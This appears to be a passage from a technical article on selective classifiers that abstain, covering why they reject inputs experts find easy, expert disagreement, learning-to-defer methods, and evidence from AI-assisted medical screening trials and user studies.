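Product reviews are a good example because the original label comes from the person who knows best. *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (De Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) examined reviews that all its classifiers had misclassified as positive or negative. Four people with backgrounds in computer science or linguistics judged each review. They blamed the original label, not the classifiers, for about a third of the errors on Amazon product reviews.

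In that dataset, "positive" means that the customer gave the product four or five stars. If the label is supposed to record what the customer thought, the stars are better evidence than a stranger's reading of the text, unless the customer clicked the wrong number. Readers are better placed to judge if the label is supposed to record what the text expresses. The evaluators also saw both the original label and the classifiers' answer, so the re-labelling was not blind, and they checked reviews on which the classifiers' answers had been counted as errors, not reviews on which the classifiers had abstained.

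Toxic comments raise a similar difficulty. Villate-Castillo and colleagues want moderators to make the final decision because moderators know a website's rules, but members of the public labelled the data. If moderators re-labelled the rejected comments, some labels would change only because the rules differ from public opinion.

Experience does not reliably identify the best expert either. In the archaeological survey, the five specialists with the most experience of frost agreed less with the researchers' labels (median kappa about 0.17) than the ten with some experience did (0.45). The groups are tiny, and without an outside test we cannot tell whether the most experienced specialists or the labels were wrong.

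| Field | Who gave the original label | What a changed label could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases | A panel of judges | Other judges would have voted differently, but the decision still stands in law |
| Document review | A reviewer, or a senior lawyer on appeal | Somebody misapplied the written guidelines |
| Toxic comments | Members of the public | The new readers have different values or follow different rules |
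| Product reviews | The customer, through a star rating | The text does not convey the customer's opinion |
| Frost in sediments | The researchers, sometimes after long discussion | Other specialists interpret the image differently |

Of these, document review is the most like medicine, because a careful reader can use written guidelines to show that a label is wrong. Toxic comments are the least like it. If the label is a majority vote, saying that the classifier "would have erred" means only that most readers would have disagreed with it. The other two claims about hard cases also become difficult to separate, because once readers have understood a comment and still disagree about whether it is toxic, no further fact about the comment could show which of them is right.

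## Why does a classifier abstain on inputs that experts find easy?

The weak correlations for hate speech and toxic comments mean that the classifiers were often unsure about texts on which readers agreed. An abstention on an easy input wastes some of an expert's time. When the developer fixes the share of inputs to reject, each easy input rejected also takes the place of a harder one, which the classifier then accepts.

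*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures this loss by comparing a real classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but always rejects its wrong answers first. Let a be the accuracy with no abstentions and c the coverage. The ideal classifier's accuracy on accepted inputs is 100% if c is no larger than a, and a/c otherwise. In the invented example of 1,000 scans, the classifier has 90% accuracy overall and 95% at 80% coverage, where the ideal is 100%, so the gap is 5 percentage points. To close the gap, the classifier would have to reject the 40 scans it accepted but got wrong, and accept 40 more that it got right.

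Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

| Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The classifier's measurements do not determine the label |
| Approximation error | The model is too simple for the task |
| Ranking error | The confidence score puts inputs in the wrong order |
| Statistical noise | The developer had too few inputs to set the threshold or measure accuracy precisely |
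| Optimisation error and distribution shift | Training stopped short of the best fit, or new inputs differ from the training data |

Only Bayes noise resembles what people usually mean by a hard case. It does have an effect, since Rabanser and Papernot found that selective accuracy was lower on photographs whose labels people disagreed about more. But on the same photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal than a small one did, so some of the small network's difficulty came from the network rather than the photographs.

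### The model sees less than the expert

A classifier given only one chest X-ray may assign equal probabilities to a shadow being an old scar or a tumour, while a radiologist who finds the same shadow on an X-ray from ten years ago has little doubt that it is a scar.

Raghu and colleagues prove that missing information of this kind inflates a classifier's uncertainty as an estimate of expert disagreement. Let O be everything the doctor sees and x the part that the model sees. Let p(O) be the shares of doctors who would give each grade, and let U turn those shares into a disagreement score, such as the chance that two doctors give different grades. Many patients may look the same to the model, and their true average disagreement is

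E[U(p(O)) | x].

A classifier with perfect knowledge of the probabilities gives

U(E[p(O) | x]).

The classifier averages the doctors' grades over all the patients who look alike to it, then measures the spread. Suppose the doctors unanimously grade half of those patients "healthy" and the other half "diseased". The doctors don't disagree about any patient, but the average is a 50–50 split, which looks like the greatest possible disagreement.

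The theorem holds for any *concave* U, meaning that the score of an average is never lower than the average of the scores. The chance that two grades differ, the variance and the entropy are all concave. For the chance that two grades differ, the excess is exactly

Σₖ Var(pₖ(O) | x),

where pₖ is the share of doctors who choose grade k. The excess is therefore largest where the missing information would change doctors' answers most.

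Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common classes, whose inputs are numbers drawn from bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The expert sees the number, but the model sees only its absolute value, so it receives 3 for both −3 and 3.

Someone who sees the number o can calculate the probability of the class centred at 1 as 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵒ). At o = 3, this is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.75%. At o = −3, the other class has a probability of 99.75%. The model cannot tell these two cases apart, and they are equally common, so it assigns each class a probability of 50%.

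| Absolute value | Probability of the likelier class, seeing the sign | Chance that two experts differ | Classifier's estimate of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.005 | 0.50 |

(The third column assumes that experts choose each class as often as its probability suggests. If they always chose the likelier class, they would disagree even less.)

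The true chance of disagreement averages about 0.22 over all inputs, less than half the classifier's estimate. With any threshold above 0.5, this classifier rejects every input, including those at 3 that an expert would find obvious.

A model trained directly on disagreement could do better, even without seeing the sign. It could not identify the class of an input at 3, but it could learn that people who see the sign nearly always agree there. Raghu and colleagues tested this on more complicated mixtures, again hiding the signs. Models trained on disagreement separated high-disagreement from low-disagreement inputs with an AUC of 63% to 75%, compared with 56% to 69% for classifiers.

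The theorem assumes exact probabilities, so it doesn't show that every real classifier overstates disagreement. Many networks are overconfident, which pushes their estimates the other way. If a classifier overstated disagreement by the same amount on every input, the order of the inputs wouldn't change, so with fixed coverage it would still reject the same ones. Classifiers reject easy inputs when the missing information matters more for some inputs than for others.

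Classifiers can predict disagreement poorly even when they have all the relevant information. Raghu and colleagues also blurred pictures of house numbers and assigned simulated labels that were less reliable for blurrier pictures. The model trained on disagreement predicted it with an AUC of 88%, compared with 76% for the classifier.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Novelty rejection can also exclude inputs that an expert finds ordinary. For example, pathology slides from two hospitals can differ in colour because the laboratories stain them differently. A pathologist will usually look past the colour, but a network trained on one hospital's slides may reject the other's as novel.

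Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer-detection network on slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. They also tested networks on photographs with increasingly severe artificial damage. In both cases, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell further below the ideal, and they concluded that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs".

"Easy" here means the network is likely to be right. No pathologist re-read the slides, so the result doesn't show how many rejected ones a pathologist would have found straightforward.

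### Groups that are rare in the training data

An expert can learn a rare sign from a textbook, but most classifiers need examples. Suppose a certain sign always means cancer. A simple estimate of the probability of cancer given the sign, starting from even odds, is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n training cases that were all cancer. The estimate is 99% after 100 cases but only 75% after two, so a classifier that abstains below 80% would abstain after two cases, even if a radiologist finds the sign unmistakable. If the sign occurs mainly in one small group of patients, the classifier will abstain more often on that group.

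*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which models were more uncertain about under-represented groups, and warns that abstention can widen existing disparities between groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) finds that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small subgroups. It proposes abstaining only when the data are enough to rule out both possible answers. If a subgroup has only two cases and both are cancer, the data do not rule out "cancer", so this method would give an answer. This spares small groups from extra abstentions, but it also means answering on very little evidence, which a hospital might not want.

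How a developer measures uncertainty also affects which patients the classifier rejects. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021) compared several measures on a large collection of mammograms. Measures with similar overall performance produced different disparities between racial groups and between types of scanner. The variance of the model's predictions gave the smallest disparities for both. Some of the difference between scanners may reflect real difficulty, because images from a worse scanner are harder for radiologists to read too.

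A classifier does not always abstain more on one group than on others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly, with the threshold set to reject 20% of predictions. The rejection rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. But it was 15% to 18% for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% for those in Years 9 to 11, which the paper attributes to harder mathematics. That explanation is plausible, but having fewer older pupils in the training data could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing rejection rates for pupils of different ages on the same questions.

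### Can abstention make a group worse off?

A classifier can also be less accurate for one group on the inputs it accepts. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five collections of images and text in which classifiers tend to learn a misleading shortcut. For example, doctors often treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube. Doctors most need to find these patients, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

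In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more, but it rose less, or fell, for the group with the lowest accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the inputs instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In classifying celebrity photographs by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as abstentions increased.

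Jones and colleagues explain the fall with the *margin*, which they define as the classifier's confidence, made negative if its answer is wrong. At a threshold of t, the classifier rejects every input with a margin between −t and t. Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and t = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 88% on their scale.

| Average margin of the group | Accuracy with no abstentions | Accuracy at t = 1 | Share rejected |
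|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 67% |

In the bottom row, the classifier is wrong more often than right, and it is wrong most often when it is confident. Abstaining removes the uncertain answers, which were right closer to half the time. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves that includes these, raising the threshold always improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and always reduces it for a group that starts below.

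To check whether the classifiers were treating groups unequally, the researchers compared each one with a hypothetical classifier that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst-performing group. The best remedy they tested was to train the classifier to reduce its loss on whichever group currently had the highest loss. Accuracy then became similar across groups, and abstaining improved it for all of them. This training requires a group label for each training example, which many datasets lack.

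Jones and colleagues chose datasets with known shortcuts, so their results don't show how common the problem is. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found a less consistent pattern. Abstention reduced the overall error rate but did not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. Its effect on the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions was unpredictable, much like that of abstaining at random.

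### Unreliable training labels

Mistakes in the training labels can lower a classifier's confidence on inputs that experts find easy. Suppose a quarter of the clear fractures in a training set are labelled "normal" because of careless label extraction from medical reports. A classifier that reproduces the frequencies in its training data will give a clear fracture a 0.75 probability of being a fracture, and will abstain if the confidence threshold is 0.8.

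In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine how such mistakes affect individual predictions. In one of their examples, a disease affects 10% of patients, and a test misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of all patients have a wrong label, but nobody knows which ones, so any of the 91% with a negative result could be ill. They call this a "lottery of mistakes".

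They propose measuring how exposed each prediction is to this lottery:

1. Assume how often labels of each kind are wrong.
2. Randomly reverse labels at the rates this implies, to create one plausible version of the correct dataset, and discard versions with an unusual number or pattern of reversals.
3. Retrain the model on that version.
4. Repeat with new versions, and count how often the retrained model's answer for an input differs from that version's label.

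Nagaraj and colleagues call the resulting score "ambiguity", but even a clear fracture can have a high score if the labels of similar fractures are unreliable. The score also depends on the assumed error rates, which developers may have to guess.

If the audited data have the same mistakes as the training data, experts will change a quarter of the labels on these rejected fractures, even though any two experts will almost always agree with each other.

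### Poor images that people can read

Blur and poor lighting can affect a network's performance before they affect a person's. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compared radiologists and networks on mammograms with eight levels of blur, from 0.17 mm to 4 mm as measured on the breast. For soft tissue lesions, removing some fine detail affected the networks but not the radiologists. Radiologists can see blur from about 0.4 mm, and the conclusions were the same without the three levels below that, so the radiologists did not depend on this detail even when they could see that it was missing.

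A network that depends on fine detail could lose confidence in a slightly blurred image that a radiologist reads easily. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, since sensitivity to blur could also produce confident errors.

Poor images are common outside the laboratory. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a network to detect diabetic eye disease (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the network's performance and the nurses' work. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, poor lighting produced photographs that the system could not grade, which frustrated its users.

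Some photographs are ungradable even for experts. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports that in one study 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall, so rejecting them was correct.

An auditor therefore needs specialists to look at the photographs that a system calls ungradable. A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, was suitable for this because retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. With a separate count of the ungradable photographs that the specialists could grade, a clinic would know how many of those patients had needed a specialist only because of the software.

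### The threshold and the training run

Near the threshold, chance can decide whether a classifier rejects an input. If a developer aims to reject 20% of inputs and sets the threshold using a sample of 100, the classifier could easily go on to reject anywhere from 12% to 28%. With a sample of 10,000, the range would be about 19% to 21%. A different sample would move some inputs to the other side of the threshold without making them any harder or easier.

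Retraining can have a similar effect, because networks usually start training from random settings. If a scan's score averages 0.83 across training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27% of runs will put it below a threshold of 0.8. For a scan that averages 0.95 with the same standard deviation, about 0.1% of runs will.

Developers sometimes rescale a network's scores to make them more accurate as probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot point out that rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which inputs are accepted at any given coverage. But if the threshold is fixed, the same rescaling can cause new abstentions. If temperature scaling halves the log-odds of every answer, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and the classifier now abstains on an input that used to clear a threshold of 0.8. A hospital could see abstentions rise after a software update that didn't change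 how the classifier ranks its scans.

An auditor with access to the training process can retrain the classifier several times and note how often it rejects each input. If only some versions reject an input that experts find easy, the cause is probably instability near the threshold. If every version rejects it, a more systematic cause is likely, such as missing information or a rare group.

### Abstention as a pretext

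The causes so far are accidental, but a provider could also deliberately make a model abstain on people it would rather not serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" instead of refusing them, then puts them through a long review or makes burdensome demands until they give up. Regulators see few refusals, and the lender can describe the delays as caution.

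Rabanser and colleagues show that a provider can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group without making its answers less accurate. Checking accuracy alone would miss this, but comparing confidence with accuracy can reveal it. If a model is about 60% confident in its answers for one group and 95% of them are right, it is underconfident for that group. The researchers propose that an outside auditor make this comparison on a reference dataset, using cryptographic proofs that the confidence scores come from the model actually in use. The provider can keep the model itself secret.

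The reference dataset must include enough people from the affected group. A mismatch doesn't prove intent, because noisy labels or too few training examples can make a model underconfident by accident. Expert re-labelling has limited use for loans, since a loan officer's opinion can't establish whether an applicant would have repaid.

### Confident answers on hard inputs

The opposite failure, a confident answer on an input that experts find hard, is more dangerous because nobody sends the input to a person to check. Ordinary training can cause it. Suppose that for every image of a certain kind, three of five experts say "abnormal" and two say "normal". If the developer keeps only the majority label, the training data doesn't record the disagreement, and the classifier learns to answer "abnormal" with nearly 100% confidence.

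Shortcuts and unfamiliar data can cause confident errors as well as needless abstentions. Jones and colleagues found unusually many confident errors in the groups where the shortcut failed. Rabanser and Papernot describe classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong" when the data change. A classifier given slides from a new hospital could therefore abstain needlessly on some and be overconfident on others.

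Auditing only the rejected inputs cannot show whether a classifier tends to reject the inputs that experts disagree about. Suppose two classifiers each reject 200 of 1,000 scans, and experts disagree about 60 of the 200 in both cases. Of the 800 accepted scans, experts disagree about 8 for the first classifier and 240 for the second. Experts therefore disagree about 30% of the scans the second classifier rejects and 30% of those it accepts, so its abstentions are unrelated to expert disagreement.

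| | Disputed, rejected | Disputed, accepted | Share of disputed scans that the classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 88% |
| Classifier B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 20% |

Classifier B is no better than chance at finding disputed scans, but an auditor who looked only at the rejected scans would get the same result for both classifiers.

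A control arm would easily distinguish these two, but a small one can miss a rarer problem. If experts re-label 60 accepted scans and disagree about none, the true disagreement rate among accepted scans could still be nearly 5%, or about 39 of the 800.

The auditor can also take a separate sample where confident errors are likely, such as at a new hospital or among patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) offers a way to choose which groups to sample. It removes more and more of the uncertain predictions and measures the performance gap between subgroups on the rest. If the gap grows, the model is too confident in its wrong answers for one subgroup.

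Another check is to train a second model to predict when the classifier will be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot explain that if the second model identifies errors better than the classifier's own confidence score does, that score ranks inputs badly. If the second model predicts an error on an input that the classifier accepts with high confidence, that input is a good candidate for expert re-labelling.

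Both checks count errors against the original labels, so neither can detect an image that is labelled "abnormal" and confidently classified as "abnormal", but that two in five experts would call "normal". To find such images, the auditor has to rely on the random sample.

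## Should the inputs experts find hard be the ones handed to them?

When a classifier rejects a scan, the hospital will usually send it to a doctor. If an audit finds that doctors disagree about the rejected scans, the classifier's makers can claim that it recognises hard cases. But the same finding suggests that one more doctor's opinion won't help much.

Suppose a classifier rejects 100 scans, each either normal or abnormal, and would have labelled 60 of them correctly. Sending all 100 to an expert replaces the classifier's 40 errors with the expert's. If every expert is right with probability q and they err independently, two experts will disagree on a fraction 2q(1 − q) of the scans.

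| Accuracy of each expert | Scans on which two experts disagree | Errors after referral | Errors saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 5 | 35 |
| 80% | 32% | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 48% | 40 | 0 |

An auditor looking for hard cases would rate the bottom row highest, even though the hospital pays for 100 readings there and gains nothing. In the top row, the auditor might conclude that the classifier wastes experts' time on easy scans, although one expert would remove 35 of its 40 errors.

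Experts' errors are rarely independent, but disagreement still limits how many errors referral can prevent. When only two answers are possible and two experts disagree, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 48 of 100 scans, they make at least 48 errors between them, so their average accuracy is at most 76%. Referral to one of them then prevents at most 16 errors on average. It could prevent none, because both experts may also be wrong about scans on which they agree.

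A panel would do only slightly better. The majority of three independent experts who are each right 60% of the time is right about 65% of the time. Over 100 scans, that prevents about five errors but takes 300 readings. If the scans don't contain the answer, even that gain may disappear, because all three experts will tend to choose the more likely class. Biopsies could remove all 40 errors that a single expert would make.

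### A warning or a division of labour

A developer may want abstention to work as a *warning* that no single reading of an input is reliable. The rejected inputs should then be ones that need another test, more information or a panel. Hamid and colleagues treated abstention this way when they suggested further tests for patients whose liver scans the classifier rejected. Or the developer may want a *division of labour*, where the rejected inputs are those an expert gets right more often than the classifier does.

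The earlier example of the husky in the snow suits a division of labour between the classifier and the expert, while the lump that only a biopsy can diagnose calls for a warning.

The two aims can require opposite decisions about the same patients. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging how badly a liver is scarred. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the work between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. If radiologists also disagree most about early scarring, which would be unsurprising, the model should keep the cases they find hardest.

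### Learning to defer

Researchers call training for a division of labour *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count one error whenever the final answer is wrong, whoever gave it. Let h(x) be the classifier's answer, m the expert's answer and y the correct label, and let r(x) be 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. The loss for one input is

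1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1].

The best rule is to defer to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. This rule compares the classifier's probability of being right with the expert's on the same kind of input, whereas Chow's rule compares it with a fixed threshold.

Experts also cost money. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for this by adding a fixed fee to the penalty for an expert's error. Mozannar and Sontag point out that if deferring always has the same cost, their loss becomes the ordinary loss for a classifier with a reject option. A conclusive test such as a biopsy has a roughly constant cost, because its price doesn't depend on how hard the scan is to read. A hospital could therefore compare using the classifier, asking an expert and ordering a conclusive test.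 The table assumes that asking an expert costs 0.05 times as much as an error, and that a conclusive test costs 0.2 times as much.

| Chance the classifier is right | Chance the expert is right | Cost of the classifier's answer | Cost of asking the expert | Cost of the test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Classifier |
| 85% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Expert |
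| 60% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Expert |
| 60% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Test |

A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the input in the second row, although an expert would do better on it. It would reject both of the last two inputs, and the hospital would have to work out which patient needs a doctor and which needs a test.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's list of classes. On each example, training rewards the network for giving the correct class a high probability and, if the expert labelled the example correctly, for giving "defer" a high probability too. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the network has to divide them between the two. If the most likely class has a true probability p and the expert is right with probability e, an ideal network gives that class p/(1 + e) and gives "defer" e/(1 + e). With p = 0.7 and e = 0.9,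 these are 0.37 and 0.47, so the network defers.

The developer can also give less weight to examples that the expert gets right, so that a limited classifier concentrates on the others. In 200 trials on artificial data, where the classifier could only separate the classes with a flat boundary, completely ignoring those examples raised the combined accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over a simpler method. That method trains one model to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then uses whichever is more confident. A classifier trained to ignore what experts do well will tend to be poor at inputs they find easy, and will abstain on them by design.

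Mozannar and Sontag also tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about fifty people. For each photograph, their simulated expert gave one of those people's answers at random, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The fourth column below can be calculated from the other three.

| | Share the network classified | Network's accuracy on those | Combined accuracy | Expert's accuracy on the rest |
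|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | 52% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 93% |
| Separate confidence scores | 79% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 91% |

The same figures imply that the expert would have been right on about 97% of the photographs that the first network kept. So the deferred photographs were harder for people than the others, and an audit with a control arm would probably have found more disagreement about them. Deferring them was still worthwhile. Experts can outperform the classifier on rejected inputs even if they find them harder than accepted ones, so deciding which inputs to give experts requires comparing the expert with the classifier on the same inputs.

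A good expert does not guarantee a good combined system, though. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged as offensive when they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when the method with separate confidence scores divided the tweets between them.

These methods need the expert's answers on many inputs, and they learn when to trust that particular expert. Later work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends them to several experts and to cases where some experts' answers are missing.

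### When doctors add nothing

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, later published in *Nature Medicine*) presents CoDoC, a deferral system that works with an existing medical AI. CoDoC estimates the range of AI confidence scores in which doctors do better than the AI, using past cases where the score, the doctors' opinion and the correct diagnosis are known. It defers to doctors only when a score falls in that range.

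One test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England. The truth came from biopsies and 39 months of follow-up, which found 414 cancers.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to that double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC would have reduced the number of readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. It also deferred more often for women over 70, on whose scans the AI did worse than radiologists, although it had no information about age.

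In the second test, referral sometimes gained almost nothing. In Dhaka, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues used the laboratory results to compare radiologists with five commercial AI systems. For three systems, deferring some X-rays to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Deferral did not significantly improve results for the two strongest systems.

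To check whether a better rule would have helped those two systems, the researchers fitted CoDoC to the test data itself, which would normally be cheating, and allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, they found almost no gain. Radiologists might well disagree about the X-rays on which these systems have low confidence, which would count as a success in an audit, but sending those X-rays to a radiologist would not make the screening noticeably more accurate.

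All of this was simulated on old records. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped build CoDoC, describes the settings as "hypothetical". Doctors who know that a computer has passed them a difficult case may read it differently.

### Breast screening by confidence

Screening programmes have since tested similar ideas on a much larger scale. In a Dutch study described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), an AI estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty was low, the AI's output alone determined whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan. The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past exams and tested them on the other half.

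The AI was certain about 38% of exams. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists reading every exam, and recall rates were also nearly equal. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest, so it was less reliable on the exams it was uncertain about.

Three of the cancers show that this differs from finding cases that divide experts. The AI alone would have missed two of them, but it was uncertain about both, and in each case both radiologists thought the woman needed more tests. Those abstentions were useful because the experts agreed. The third was the only cancer found at screening that the combined system would have missed through a confident AI error, and here the radiologists had split, with one seeing nothing wrong and the other something suspicious. RSNA presents these cases as illustrations,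 so they don't show how common either pattern is.

Germany has used a related system in routine screening. *Nationwide real world implementation of AI* (2025) reports the PRAIM study of 463,094 women, 260,739 of whom were screened with AI support. The AI labels clearly normal exams "normal", alerts radiologists to highly suspicious ones, and makes no prediction when it is not confident. Radiologists using it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. *PRAIM*, an account by Vara, the company that makes the system, reports a 17.6% improvement in detection with no increase in false positives. However, radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the exams read with and without it may have differed in other ways. The rates also cover the whole programme, so they don't show how well radiologists read the exams on which the AI abstained.

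Vara now has European certification for a version that can triage exams autonomously. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the company monitors each site and returns it to full radiologist reading if performance signals fall outside set limits.

The newest trials mostly sort exams by risk, not by confidence. In AITIC, a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, the AI labelled 19,917 low-risk exams normal and left the rest to radiologists, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Ordinary double reading found 198 cancers. The AI strategy found 15% more, according to a secondary source, RT Medical's *AITIC Study Confirms AI Readiness for Routine Breast Screening*.

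MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the AI sent each exam to one or two radiologists (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds and include some that the screening missed. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, close enough that the trial's conclusion is only that AI support was no worse. Earlier results, in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, showed 44% less reading and 29% more cancers detected with AI.

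MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a computer can safely direct radiologists' attention, because it was randomised and had an outside standard. But an exam that obviously shows cancer is high-risk without being uncertain, so neither MASAI nor AITIC tests whether uncertain exams specifically should go to radiologists.

Knowing who is better overall doesn't settle that question either. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the AI alone did worse than radiologists, but dividing the exams between them did better than either alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in British data, the AI found more cancers than the first radiologist (a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%), with slightly lower specificity. When the researchers installed the system at 12 sites, they found the incoming data had shifted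 and the threshold needed recalibrating. A deferral rule that suits one hospital may therefore send the wrong cases to doctors at another.

### How do people judge a system that abstains?

Even where the expert is no better than the classifier, the classifier may protect the expert from a bad suggestion by abstaining. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The correct answers came from the people who wrote the phrases, so the answers did not depend on readers' opinions.

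A fictitious computer system suggested the correct answer for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous ones, it behaved differently in each of three groups.

| On ambiguous phrases, the system | Participants' accuracy on them | Trustworthiness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the correct answer | 76% | 5.78 |
| Abstained | 69% | 5.72 |
| Suggested the wrong answer | 42% | 5.88 |

Wrong suggestions hurt far more than correct ones helped, and the 7-point benefit of correct suggestions was not statistically significant. If a system gave both kinds and people reacted to each as they did here, it would have to be right on more than about 79% of ambiguous phrases to do better than making no suggestions (0.79 × 76% + 0.21 × 42% = 69%). A classifier that is right on 60% of its rejected inputs falls well short. Many participants were unaware of the influence, and 56% of those given wrong suggestions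 said the system had not affected their decisions.

Abstaining did not measurably reduce trust in the system, but with about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a drop of half a point. Its participants were members of the public doing a task with nothing at stake, and the system abstained only on phrases that people found ambiguous. Papenmeier and colleagues leave for later work how people react when a system abstains on clear inputs. Radiologists who keep receiving obvious scans might trust the system less than these participants did.

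### Which audit result does each aim need?

If a rejection is meant as a warning, the auditor hopes to find that experts disagree or express doubt more often on rejected inputs than on accepted ones. This would show that a single reading is unreliable, but the right response depends on the cause. If experts agree once they see the patient's history, the hospital should supply the history. If they agree after discussion, a panel may be enough. If neither helps, the patient needs a test. Looking for disagreement will also miss inputs like the lump, which radiologists label unanimously.

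To judge whether work is divided well between the classifier and the expert, the auditor has to compare the expert's answer on each rejected input with the answer the classifier withheld, and check both against the truth. Low disagreement among experts is encouraging, since experts who often disagree can't all be accurate. The auditor should make the same comparison on accepted inputs, because an expert who is also much better than the classifier on those should receive more of them.

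*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* scored an AI and one emergency physician on the same chest X-rays, using CT scans as the truth. Both caught 45% of the abnormalities, only one of them caught another 45%, and neither caught the remaining 10%. To turn this into a deferral rule, the auditor would need to know whether the AI had low confidence in the cases the physician got right.

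A label-change rate can't replace the outside standard. Suppose an expert changes the labels on 40 of 100 rejected scans. Suppose the classifier's withheld answers match 60 of the original labels, and differ from them at the same rate whether or not the expert changed the label.

| What biopsies show | Classifier's errors | Expert's errors | Errors saved by referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every original label was right | 40 | 40 | 0 |
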